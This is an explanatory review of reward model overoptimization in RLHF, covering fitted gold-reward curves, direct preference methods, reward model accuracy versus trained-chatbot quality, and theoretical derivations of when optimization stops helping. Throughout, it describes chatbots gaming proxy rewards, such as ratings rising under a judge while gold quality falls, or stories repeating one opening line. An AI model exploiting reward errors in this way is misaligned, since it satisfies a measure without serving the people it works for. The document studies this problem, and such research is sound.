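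One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest among 10 responses, with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Among 100 responses, it scored a description of a tornado highest, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Among 30,000, its highest-scoring response was an answer about potholes with a gold reward of 0.55. The gold model scored this answer above the correct one, so gold reward counts as true quality only by definition.

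### A curve with a peak

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. On average over many prompts, the gain in gold reward closely followed two formulas:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold reward rises at the start and β how soon the gains are lost. The best-of-N curve is a parabola with its peak at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

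Suppose α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, with gold reward measured in standard deviations. The gain in gold reward is 0.67 at N = 10 and peaks at 0.80 when d = 2, which corresponds to 4 nats or about 147 responses. It falls to 0.76 at N = 1,000 and 0.53 at N = 60,000. At d = 4, or 24 million responses, the selected answer is no better than a random one. Halving β would double the peak gain and move the peak to 24 million responses, far more than anyone would draw in practice.

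The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). It then falls more gradually than the best-of-N curve, returning to zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak, compared with four times for best-of-N. The formula can't be exact near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to N = 60,000. The formula therefore does more than fit the data used to choose it, although they had no derivation for it.

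Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward, so the amount that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold reward at a given KL divergence and had about the same effect as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on the training settings. A 6-billion-parameter chatbot gained less because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

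### Larger proxies and more labels

Larger proxies could be optimized further before gold reward declined. For best-of-N, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit every size and only β fell as the proxy grew, so a larger proxy helped mainly by delaying the decline.

More labels also raised the gold reward and narrowed its gap to the proxy reward, but the researchers write that the effect of data on the coefficients was "not as cleanly described". Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Training on new pairs helped more than repeating the same ones. Log-loss on held-out pairs was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 pairs, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 pairs, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Aouad and colleagues later proposed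 a law that combines data and KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxies with equal log-loss on held-out pairs would withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and training data, but their results support this only weakly. If it were true, a developer could also use a generalization bound on log-loss to help judge how far to optimize.

### Chatbots trained directly on preference pairs

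Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summary comparisons. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, which are related methods with different loss functions, and trained with each at seven strengths of the KL constraint. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

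With all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the model moved away from its starting point. Under weak constraints, most runs did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model's win rate fell almost immediately, while the largest model's showed little or no decline with IPO. Penalizing long summaries changed the curve but did not prevent the decline.

The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in d, which is the best-of-N formula apart from a constant, fitted about as well. These data therefore don't show whether the logarithm is needed.

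With DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the model's implicit reward on preference pairs had little or no relation to the win rate. With IPO, the relation was weakly positive, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

Rafailov and colleagues blame a training objective that many different models can minimize. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses that start out equally likely, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The loss is then lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. A model that gives each of them 1% and C the remaining 98% therefore minimizes the loss, even though no annotator compared C with A or B.

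### Accuracy as a forecast of the trained chatbot

Frick and colleagues tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts how people rate a chatbot trained with it. They had nine reward models score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts and trained a separate copy of an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on each model's preferences. Users of Chatbot Arena then compared the chatbots in 12,190 votes. The reward models' accuracy on earlier Arena votes was the best predictor of the chatbots' ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. Giving more weight to the kinds of prompt on which each reward model was weakest raised the correlation to 0.80, perhaps because training exploits those weaknesses. Scores on RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings.

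With only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers compared many measures before singling out this one. The chatbots also differed little. According to the ratings, the best would win about 55% of votes against the original chatbot, and four of the nine scored slightly below the original.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, 2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter network, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 proxy-gold pairs. For each pair, they divided the gold reward gained by optimizing the proxy by the gold reward gained by optimizing the gold model directly. The rank correlation between this ratio and the proxy's accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-N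 and 0.61 for PPO.

Proxies of similar accuracy could still behave very differently. As N grew, the gold reward hardly declined for any proxy with one gold model, but declined for nearly all of them with another. If a proxy's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, its accuracy would determine how much gold reward comes with each point of proxy reward, and the gold reward would never decline. Since it did decline, the real errors must be more harmful than such noise.

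Wen and colleagues also looked for better test pairs. For PPO, accuracy was most informative when the preferred response was among the best and the other was mediocre, presumably because PPO moves the chatbot towards high-scoring responses. Ranking five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlations only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66–0.67. Testing on responses from the chatbot to be optimized did not reliably help.

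Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models train better chatbots than the most accurate ones. They trained small language models to answer factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness saved at different stages of their own training, and found this pattern on all three tasks.

This is weak evidence that high accuracy does harm. If ten reward models were equally good for training, one of the nine less accurate ones would get the top result 90% of the time by chance. The judges were also reward models, with accuracies of 70 to 78%, less than a point above the most accurate ones used in training. The experiments covered only one dataset and one reward model architecture, as the paper acknowledges.

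### Perfect accuracy and slow training

A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still work poorly for reinforcement learning, because accuracy doesn't measure the size of reward differences. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make a response more likely if its reward is above the chatbot's average and less likely if it is below. If the chatbot's likely responses all have nearly the same reward, each update is tiny. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the reward's variance over the chatbot's responses. Dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long.

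To test this, they used a public reward model as the gold model and trained five proxies on different mixes of pairs written by the chatbot itself and pairs from UltraFeedback. They also built a sixth reward model by compressing the gold rewards without changing their order. All the models had the same overall reward scale. The table shows three of the proxies, the compressed model and the gold model.

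| Reward model | Variance on the chatbot's responses | Accuracy on the chatbot's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all pairs from the chatbot | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, half from the chatbot | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, none from the chatbot | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold rewards | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. During the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one proxy raised the gold reward more than training on the gold model itself. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. The squeezed model would not be at a disadvantage in best-of-N, where only the order of the scores matters.

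After one pass, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the chatbot's own responses. These figures come from only six reward models, including the artificial one. The five ordinary proxies rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the chatbot's responses. The experiment shows that perfect accuracy isn't sufficient, but it doesn't show that variance matters more than accuracy among reward models that developers would train.

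High variance isn't sufficient either. In a second experiment with four public reward models and several chatbots, the reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance. It produced the largest increase in its own score, but not the largest increase in gold reward. The best reward model also differed between chatbots, so no single ranking can be right for all of them.

### Judges that reason and judges that only answer

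Raychev and colleagues found a more systematic conflict between accuracy and usefulness. They trained story-writing chatbots with their reasoning judges and with their answer-only judges, which were less accurate at every size.

A chatbot wrote two stories for each prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders to cancel out any preference for whichever story came first. The chatbot learned from the verdicts through DPO, then wrote new stories for the next round. At regular intervals, the gold judge (the 32-billion-parameter model that had labelled the other judges' training data) compared stories from the different chatbots. The researchers turned its verdicts into Elo ratings, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The table shows the highest rating reached with an answer-only judge minus the highest reached with a reasoning judge of the same size.

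| Chatbot parameters | Judge parameters | Lead of answer-only judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
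| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judge produced the better chatbot in seven of the eight settings. Its average advantage across all eight was 126 points, and five of the intervals exclude zero. The intervals account for uncertainty about the gold judge's comparisons but not for variation between training runs.

Ratings also fell less with answer-only judges, ending training an average of 60 points below their peak, compared with 130 for reasoning judges. In a run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the chatbot's rating from that judge rose by 163 points between updates 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell by 301. Gao and colleagues measured the same pattern of overoptimization with numerical rewards.

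More optimization sometimes helped. With an answer-only judge, making the KL constraint fifty times weaker raised the highest gold rating from 357 to 1,122. Larger judges generally helped too, even when larger than the chatbot. The 4-billion-parameter chatbot did best with the 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge. Among reasoning judges, however, the 8-billion-parameter judge was slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

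These results don't show that reasoning itself makes a judge worse for training, because the judges' training methods also differed. The answer-only judges learned to imitate the gold judge's verdicts, while the reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning on whether their final verdict was correct. The gold judge also belongs to the same model family as the others and, like the answer-only judges, answers without reasoning, so its verdicts may resemble theirs.

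The researchers checked this with a different judge of 235 billion parameters, again from the same family. It compared the best-rated versions of the 4-billion-parameter chatbots on 40 prompts in each of two settings. The version trained by an answer-only judge won 17 of 40 comparisons (95% interval 28.5 to 57.8%) when the training judges had 4 billion parameters and 25 of 40 (47.0 to 75.8%) when they had 14 billion. Raychev and colleagues call the result inconclusive, but it conflicts with the size of the effect in the gold ratings, which imply win rates of about 69% and 82%, both above the corresponding intervals. Much of the measured advantage therefore seems to depend on the choice of gold judge.

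A chatbot could also get a high gold rating despite an obvious fault. When the chatbot and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's best chatbot opened with the same line. A person reading a dozen stories would notice the repetition, but a judge that sees only one pair at a time can't detect it.

### From gold reward to human judgment

A gold model is most useful for comparing one proxy with another. It supplies unlimited consistent labels, so researchers can vary the proxy's size or the amount of data and attribute any change in the gold-reward curve to that variable. The finding that larger proxies can be optimized further before quality falls may well carry over to human preferences, but the exact KL divergence at which quality peaks is much less likely to.

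The gold model is itself an imperfect proxy for human preferences. Reward models in the InstructGPT project agreed with annotators on about 70% of pairs, and not all the disagreement was label noise. A chatbot that maximized such a gold reward could overoptimize it too, and this would count as improvement in a synthetic experiment.

Gao and colleagues point out that gold and proxy models may also share mistakes. If both overvalue long answers, the chatbot can write ever longer ones while both rewards rise. The measured gap then understates the problem, and the peak in gold reward appears later than it would with human judges. A gold model from a different family with different training data is a more demanding test, because mistakes the two models don't share would show up as a gap.

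Human evaluation of the trained chatbot doesn't need a gold model, but it has two problems. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a poor chatbot doesn't necessarily mean a poor reward model, because the outcome also depends on the training algorithm, the chatbot's architecture and the computing budget. Human approval is also used for both training and testing. If annotators mistake a confident wrong answer for a good one, the reward model learns to favour such answers, and voters who make the same mistake will rate the chatbot highly.

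## Mathematical derivations of the overoptimization curve

Theory accounts well for the rising part of the overoptimization curve. Gold reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and under simple assumptions a developer can calculate the slope from held-out accuracy. The fall is harder to predict because it depends on the reward model's errors among its highest-scoring responses, where two reward models with the same accuracy can differ completely.

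### From average error to the error on the chosen response

A generalization bound for a reward model can at best limit its mean squared error on responses from the reference policy. Best-of-N sampling selects one of N responses drawn from that policy. A response can be selected only if it is among the N draws, so its probability rises by at most a factor of N, and so does the mean squared error. If the error is 0.04 under the reference policy, it can reach at most 2.56 when N is 64.

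Errors come close to this limit when they are concentrated among the highest-scoring responses. Suppose one response in 64 gets a score that is 1.6 too high, enough to beat every other response, and all other scores are exact. The mean squared error is then 0.04. A sample of 64 responses includes at least one of these overrated responses nearly two thirds of the time, so the average overestimate rises from 0.025 for a random response to 1.0 for the highest-scoring response in the sample. Only 3% of held-out pairs contain an overrated response, so these errors lower accuracy by at most 3 percentage points.

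The Cauchy–Schwarz argument that Tang and colleagues use for reward shift gives a slightly tighter limit on the average error. This limit is the root-mean-square error times the square root of the average squared probability ratio. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives formulas that show this average is at most N²/(2N − 1), or about 32 for N = 64. The average error is then at most 1.14, slightly above the 1.0 in the example.

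### Coverage and the choice of N

Drawing more responses also makes it more likely that at least one is good. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, weigh this benefit against the growing error. They compare best-of-N with a better target policy and measure how well the reference policy covers the target's responses. The coverage coefficient C is the target's probability of a response divided by the reference policy's, averaged over the target's responses. A target that produces only the best sixteenth of the reference policy's responses has C = 16.

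If this ratio never exceeds C for any response, and N is at least C, the gold reward of best-of-N falls short of the target's by at most

R × exp(−N/C) + ε√N,

up to a constant factor. R is the range of the rewards and ε the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. The first term covers the risk that no good response is among the draws, and the second is the change of distribution. With R = 10, C = 16 and ε = 0.2, the sum is 4.5 for N = 16, 1.8 for N = 64 and 6.3 for N = 1,000. At N = 2,500 it reaches 10, the whole range of the rewards.

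The guaranteed gold reward therefore rises and then falls, like the measured curve. Huang and colleagues construct problems in which the loss does grow in proportion to ε√N, so the fall is not just a product of loose proofs. But these are worst cases, and measured curves fall far more slowly. Between N = 64 and N = 60,000, ε√N grows 31-fold, while the falling term in the best-of-N formula fitted by Gao and colleagues triples.

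Huang and colleagues also prove that no method of choosing among sampled responses can guarantee a shortfall below ε√C/4. Their method comes within a constant factor of this limit. It picks each response with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold. This caps how much likelier any response can become, so drawing more responses can't push the result below the guaranteed level. On grade-school mathematics problems, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while their method's accuracy levelled off. The ideal strength of the cap depends on ε and C, which a developer usually doesn't know.

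*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) finds a similar trade-off for a softer version of best-of-N, which favours high-scoring responses without always choosing the top one. When the reward model is imperfect, an intermediate degree of softness gives the best guarantee.

A bound on the largest error would be much more useful than a bound on the average error. If no score were off by more than 0.2, the chosen response's gold reward would be within 0.4 of the best among the N draws, for any N. Generalization bounds don't provide this, because they concern averages over the reference policy's responses.

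### A ceiling on the gain in reward

The square root of the KL divergence appears in the fitted formulas because it limits how much any average can change. Among all policies π, the one that maximizes t × (average reward) minus the KL divergence K multiplies each response's probability by exp(t × reward) and rescales. Comparing any other policy with this optimum gives, for every t > 0,

t × (gain in average reward) − K ≤ ln E[exp(t(r − μ))],

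where r is the reward of a response from the reference policy and μ is its mean. If the tails of r are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the right-hand side is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2,

and the best choice, t = √(2K)/σ, gives

gain ≤ σ√(2K).

Mroueh shows that the upper bound on reward gain, √(2K) standard deviations at a KL divergence of K, holds for both reinforcement learning and best-of-N, so a better training algorithm can't exceed it. If rewards have somewhat heavier tails, the bound includes an additional term proportional to K. For normally distributed rewards, the bound is nearly exact. For example, best-of-64 has a KL divergence of 3.17 nats, which gives a bound of 2.52 standard deviations, and the highest of 64 normal draws is on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean.

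The ceiling applies to both the proxy and gold rewards. If the gold reward is normally distributed and measured in standard deviations, the coefficient α in the best-of-N formula can't exceed √2, or about 1.41. But because the ceiling keeps rising, it doesn't determine whether the gold reward keeps rising, levels off or collapses.

### Normally distributed noise

Predicting the gold reward itself requires an assumption about the proxy's errors. In the simplest case, the proxy reward is the sum of the gold reward and independent noise, both normally distributed. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and gold rewards. Gao and colleagues show that among responses whose proxy reward is x above average, the average gold reward is ρ²x above its own average. Optimization therefore raises the gold reward by a fixed share, ρ², of the gain in proxy reward, and the rest of that gain comes from selecting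 responses with high noise.

For a policy that maximizes the proxy at a given KL divergence, the gold reward rises by

ρσ√(2K),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward. In the notation of the fitted formula, α = √2 × ρ when σ = 1, and β = 0.

Held-out accuracy determines ρ here. For normal variables, the proxy and the gold reward order two responses the same way with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. An accuracy of 70% therefore gives ρ = 0.59 and α = 0.83, and an accuracy of 80% gives ρ = 0.81 and α = 1.14. These values assume that the labels always follow the gold reward. With human labels, the developer would first have to correct for annotator noise, or the estimate of ρ would be too low.

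In this model, more optimization never reduces the gold reward, however inaccurate the proxy is, so the downturn must have another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute the coefficient α to ordinary noise and β mainly to failures on responses unlike the training data. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops improving the answers.

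### Rare but enormous errors

One possible cause of overoptimization is a heavy-tailed error distribution, in which the probability of extreme errors decays more slowly than any exponential function. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then reach any average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence.

Suppose the proxy reward exceeds the gold reward by more than t with probability 1/t³. Errors above one million occur once in 10¹⁸ responses from the reference policy. A policy that produces them once in 100,000 responses, and otherwise copies the reference policy, raises its average proxy reward by at least 10. Its KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats, so if the gold reward is normal, the ceiling above limits its gain in gold reward to 0.024 standard deviations. A KL penalty gives almost no protection against such a policy.

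Kwa and colleagues also consider selecting only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the gold reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average gold reward of the selected responses eventually returns to its starting level as the threshold rises, because extreme errors account for nearly all the responses that pass.

If a reward model's errors are independent of the true reward, selecting responses that score above a threshold can't lower the average true reward below its starting level, because a better response is at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one, whatever the error distribution. The fitted best-of-N parabola does drop below the starting level once the KL divergence exceeds four times its value at the peak, which independent errors can't explain.

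Actual reward models don't appear to have such heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues tested two models on random text, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, and also tested the larger one on 16,000 chatbot responses. The scores looked roughly normal in most of these tests. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. Using the best text they found for 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. A stronger search might find worse cases, and light-tailed scores don't strictly prove that the errors are light-tailed.

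### Errors that grow with the score

Kwa and colleagues conclude that the downturn measured by Gao and colleagues probably comes from errors that depend on the gold reward. In one of their examples, the gold reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exact except on responses within 1 of the average, where it has normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. High proxy scores then go mostly to mediocre responses. As the selection threshold rises, the average gold reward climbs to about 0.74, falls to about 0.31 and then slowly approaches 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the best of the mediocre responses eventually dominate.)

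A slightly different assumption produces the fitted parabola exactly. Let z be the proxy reward in standard deviations from its mean, normally distributed under the reference policy, and suppose that the average gold reward of responses with score z is

az − b(z² − 1).

The quadratic term represents overrating that grows towards the top of the scale. The policy that maximizes the proxy at KL divergence K shifts z upward by √(2K) without changing its spread, so the average gold reward becomes

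a√(2K) − 2bK.

With d = √K, this is d(α − βd), where α = √2 × a and β = 2b. Best-of-N gives a similar curve.

In the previous section's example, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, so the gold reward peaked at 4 nats and returned to its starting level at 16. These values correspond to a = 0.57 and b = 0.1. If the rest of the variation in gold reward is independent normal noise, this proxy has a held-out accuracy of 69.1%. A second proxy with the same a but b = 0 also has an accuracy of 69.1%, yet its gold reward never falls and is 3.2 standard deviations above the start at 16 nats. The accuracies are so close because b makes the proxy less accurate on pairs of high-scoring responses and more accurate on pairs of low-scoring ones, and the two effects almost cancel. The two proxies also have similar log-losses for the same reason.

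Measuring accuracy only on high-scoring pairs would reveal the downturn in gold reward. For the first proxy, accuracy is 56% on pairs whose average score is two standard deviations above the mean and 49% on pairs at three. It crosses 50% at 2.8 standard deviations, the average score at which the gold reward peaks. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy drops when both responses have high scores. Such a drop would be expected before a downturn, but it may also occur because good responses are closer in quality.

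Mroueh reaches a related result by assuming that the proxy's overestimate grows at least in proportion to the KL divergence. The bound on the gold gain is then σ√(2K) − δK*, where δ is the assumed rate of growth, which the theory does not determine. K is the KL divergence of the trained policy and K* is that of the policy that would be optimal for the gold reward, so the bound matches the fitted formula only if the two are about equal.

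The direction of the error matters as much as its size. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that overrating every response equally can't cause a downturn in gold reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the gold reward under best-of-N has at most one turning point, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

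### Estimating both coefficients from ratings

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derive a similar formula without assuming normal scores. For a small KL divergence, the gain in human-rated quality is approximately

A√K + BK.

A is √2 times the average of gz, where g is the human rating minus its mean and z is the standardized proxy score. B is the average of gz², minus a correction for skewed proxy scores. In the quadratic example, A = √2 × a and B = −2b, so the two formulas agree.

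A developer can estimate both coefficients before optimizing, using items that several people have rated. Choi and colleagues did this with existing ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They used 30% of the items to forecast the effect of shifting weight towards high-scoring items among the other 70%. For the summaries, the average gain at 0.10 nats was 0.215 rating points. The forecast's average error was 0.017 with both terms and 0.031 with only the first.

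The method can't yet locate a peak. Its main tests stop at 0.10 nats and some extend to 0.20, about the KL divergence of best-of-2 sampling, while the peak in the earlier example is at 4 nats. A negative B shows that gains are slowing but doesn't show that they will reverse, and between a quarter and a half of the confidence intervals for B included zero. In a test that trained a small chatbot with DPO and used a second reward model in place of human ratings, the gain was about half of what an ideal policy would have achieved at the same KL divergence. The method also needs ratings of individual responses, and the paper leaves preference pairs to future work.

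### How the peak depends on the number of comparisons

None of these formulas contains the size of the training set. Aouad and colleagues add it with a deliberately simple model. There is a large pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of them admissible as answers. Annotators compare M pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards. A policy then sees the labels and the admissible responses and picks one, with a KL divergence of at most K from a reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Its average gain is at most

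σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with K is the ceiling derived above. For the other part, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The labels give no information about any other response, so choosing one of those yields no gain on average. Let Z be the largest amount by which any compared and admissible response exceeds the mean, or zero if none does. The gain is then at most the average of Z.

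An exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials. On average, at most 2pM responses are both compared and admissible, so for every t > 0,

E[exp(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM × exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) × exp(t²σ²/2).

By Jensen's inequality, exp(t × E[Z]) is no larger than the left-hand side. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[Z] ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2,

and the best t gives σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

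The researchers also show that a policy can nearly reach this limit. Annotators compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which ranks them completely. The policy then draws about e^K of the admissible responses at random and picks the highest-ranked one, much as best-of-N does. The gain is of order σ√min{K, ln(p√(2M))}. When both K and p√M are large, the two limits differ by a factor of at most about √2. With noisy Bradley–Terry labels, ranking responses by their share of wins gives the same rate with a smaller constant.

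The formula also suggests how far to optimize. If p = 0.01, the useful KL divergence grows from 2.6 nats with 600 comparisons to 8.7 with 300,000. For best-of-N, this is an increase from about 35 draws to about 16,000. However, p represents how much comparisons on one prompt help with another, and it has no direct counterpart in a real dataset.

### The experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

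The experiment by Aouad and colleagues described earlier tests the dependence on M, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The gold model labelled 300 pairs per prompt, and the dataset grew by whole prompts. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They measured the peak gold reward on new prompts under both best-of-N and the ideal KL-regularized policy, which they approximated by reweighting the sampled responses. The table shows how much of the variation in these peaks a straight line in √ln M explains.

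| Proxy parameters | Labels | Best-of-N | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 95.1% | 94.7% |
| 1.7 billion | Exact | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 96.3% | 95.3% |
| 4 billion | Exact | 97.2% | 97.0% |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but are less decisive between √ln M and ln M. With exact labels, √ln M fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies, but the difference for the smallest one could be due to chance. With noisy labels, ln M fitted slightly better. The two curves are hard to tell apart over this range because, if they agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise between those points.

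The fits also had a free slope and intercept, so they test the shape of the law but not its size. They do not test the mechanism either, because every response in the test was new, whereas in the theory a policy gains only by choosing responses that annotators have compared. The proxies must have learned features that carry over between prompts, which the model represents only through p. The gold rewards were also not normally distributed. On all four prompts that the researchers examined, the upper tail was shorter than the lower one.

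The law describes the highest attainable gold reward, not the decline that follows. In the proof, the proxy is the posterior mean, which is the average gold reward of each response given all the labels. For any policy based on those labels, average proxy reward equals average gold reward, so maximizing one also maximizes the other. Once the policy has used all the information in the comparisons, further optimization neither raises nor lowers average gold reward. A trained network has no such guarantee, because it can give a high score to a response that the labels give almost no information about.

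### Comparison with the fitted formulas

The best-of-N formula has a rising term, αd, and a falling term, βd². The table compares them with each derivation.

| Derivation | Rising term | Falling term | What a developer would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error and coverage (Huang and colleagues) | Only in a guarantee | ε√N, far too steep | Reward error and coverage |
| Ceiling (Mroueh) | At most √2 × σd | None without a further assumption | Spread of the gold reward |
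| Independent normal noise (Gao and colleagues) | √2 × ρσd | None | Held-out accuracy and spread of the gold reward |
| Independent heavy-tailed error (Kwa and colleagues) | Not specified | Falls back to the start, never below | Tails of the error |
| Small-KL expansion (Choi and colleagues) | Ad | Bd² when B is negative | Repeated ratings |
| Limited comparisons (Aouad and colleagues) | At most √2 × σd, up to a limit set by M | None | The overlap p |

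Only α can be derived from held-out accuracy, and this requires scores that are close to normal. The falling coefficient β depends on a pattern of errors that ordinary accuracy barely measures. Gao and colleagues suspected that proxies with equal log-loss would withstand optimization equally well. The two proxies with 69.1% accuracy show that this isn't true in general, but it may hold among networks trained in similar ways, because their errors probably follow similar patterns.

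None of these derivations produces the logarithm in the reinforcement-learning formula, d(α − β ln d). The quadratic example gives a parabola even for the ideal KL-regularized policy. PPO doesn't follow that ideal path, because some of its changes to the chatbot increase the KL divergence without affecting either reward. A theory that explains the logarithm would probably have to describe how PPO changes the policy during training, as well as the errors in the reward model.

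The formula can be used to estimate the benefit of collecting new labels. Suppose a developer divides the same total distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, Gao and colleagues calculate that the final gold reward is higher by βd ln k, or about 1.4βd for four stages. New labels don't change the loss from ordinary noise, but they reduce the errors that appear as the chatbot moves away from the responses that annotators have compared.
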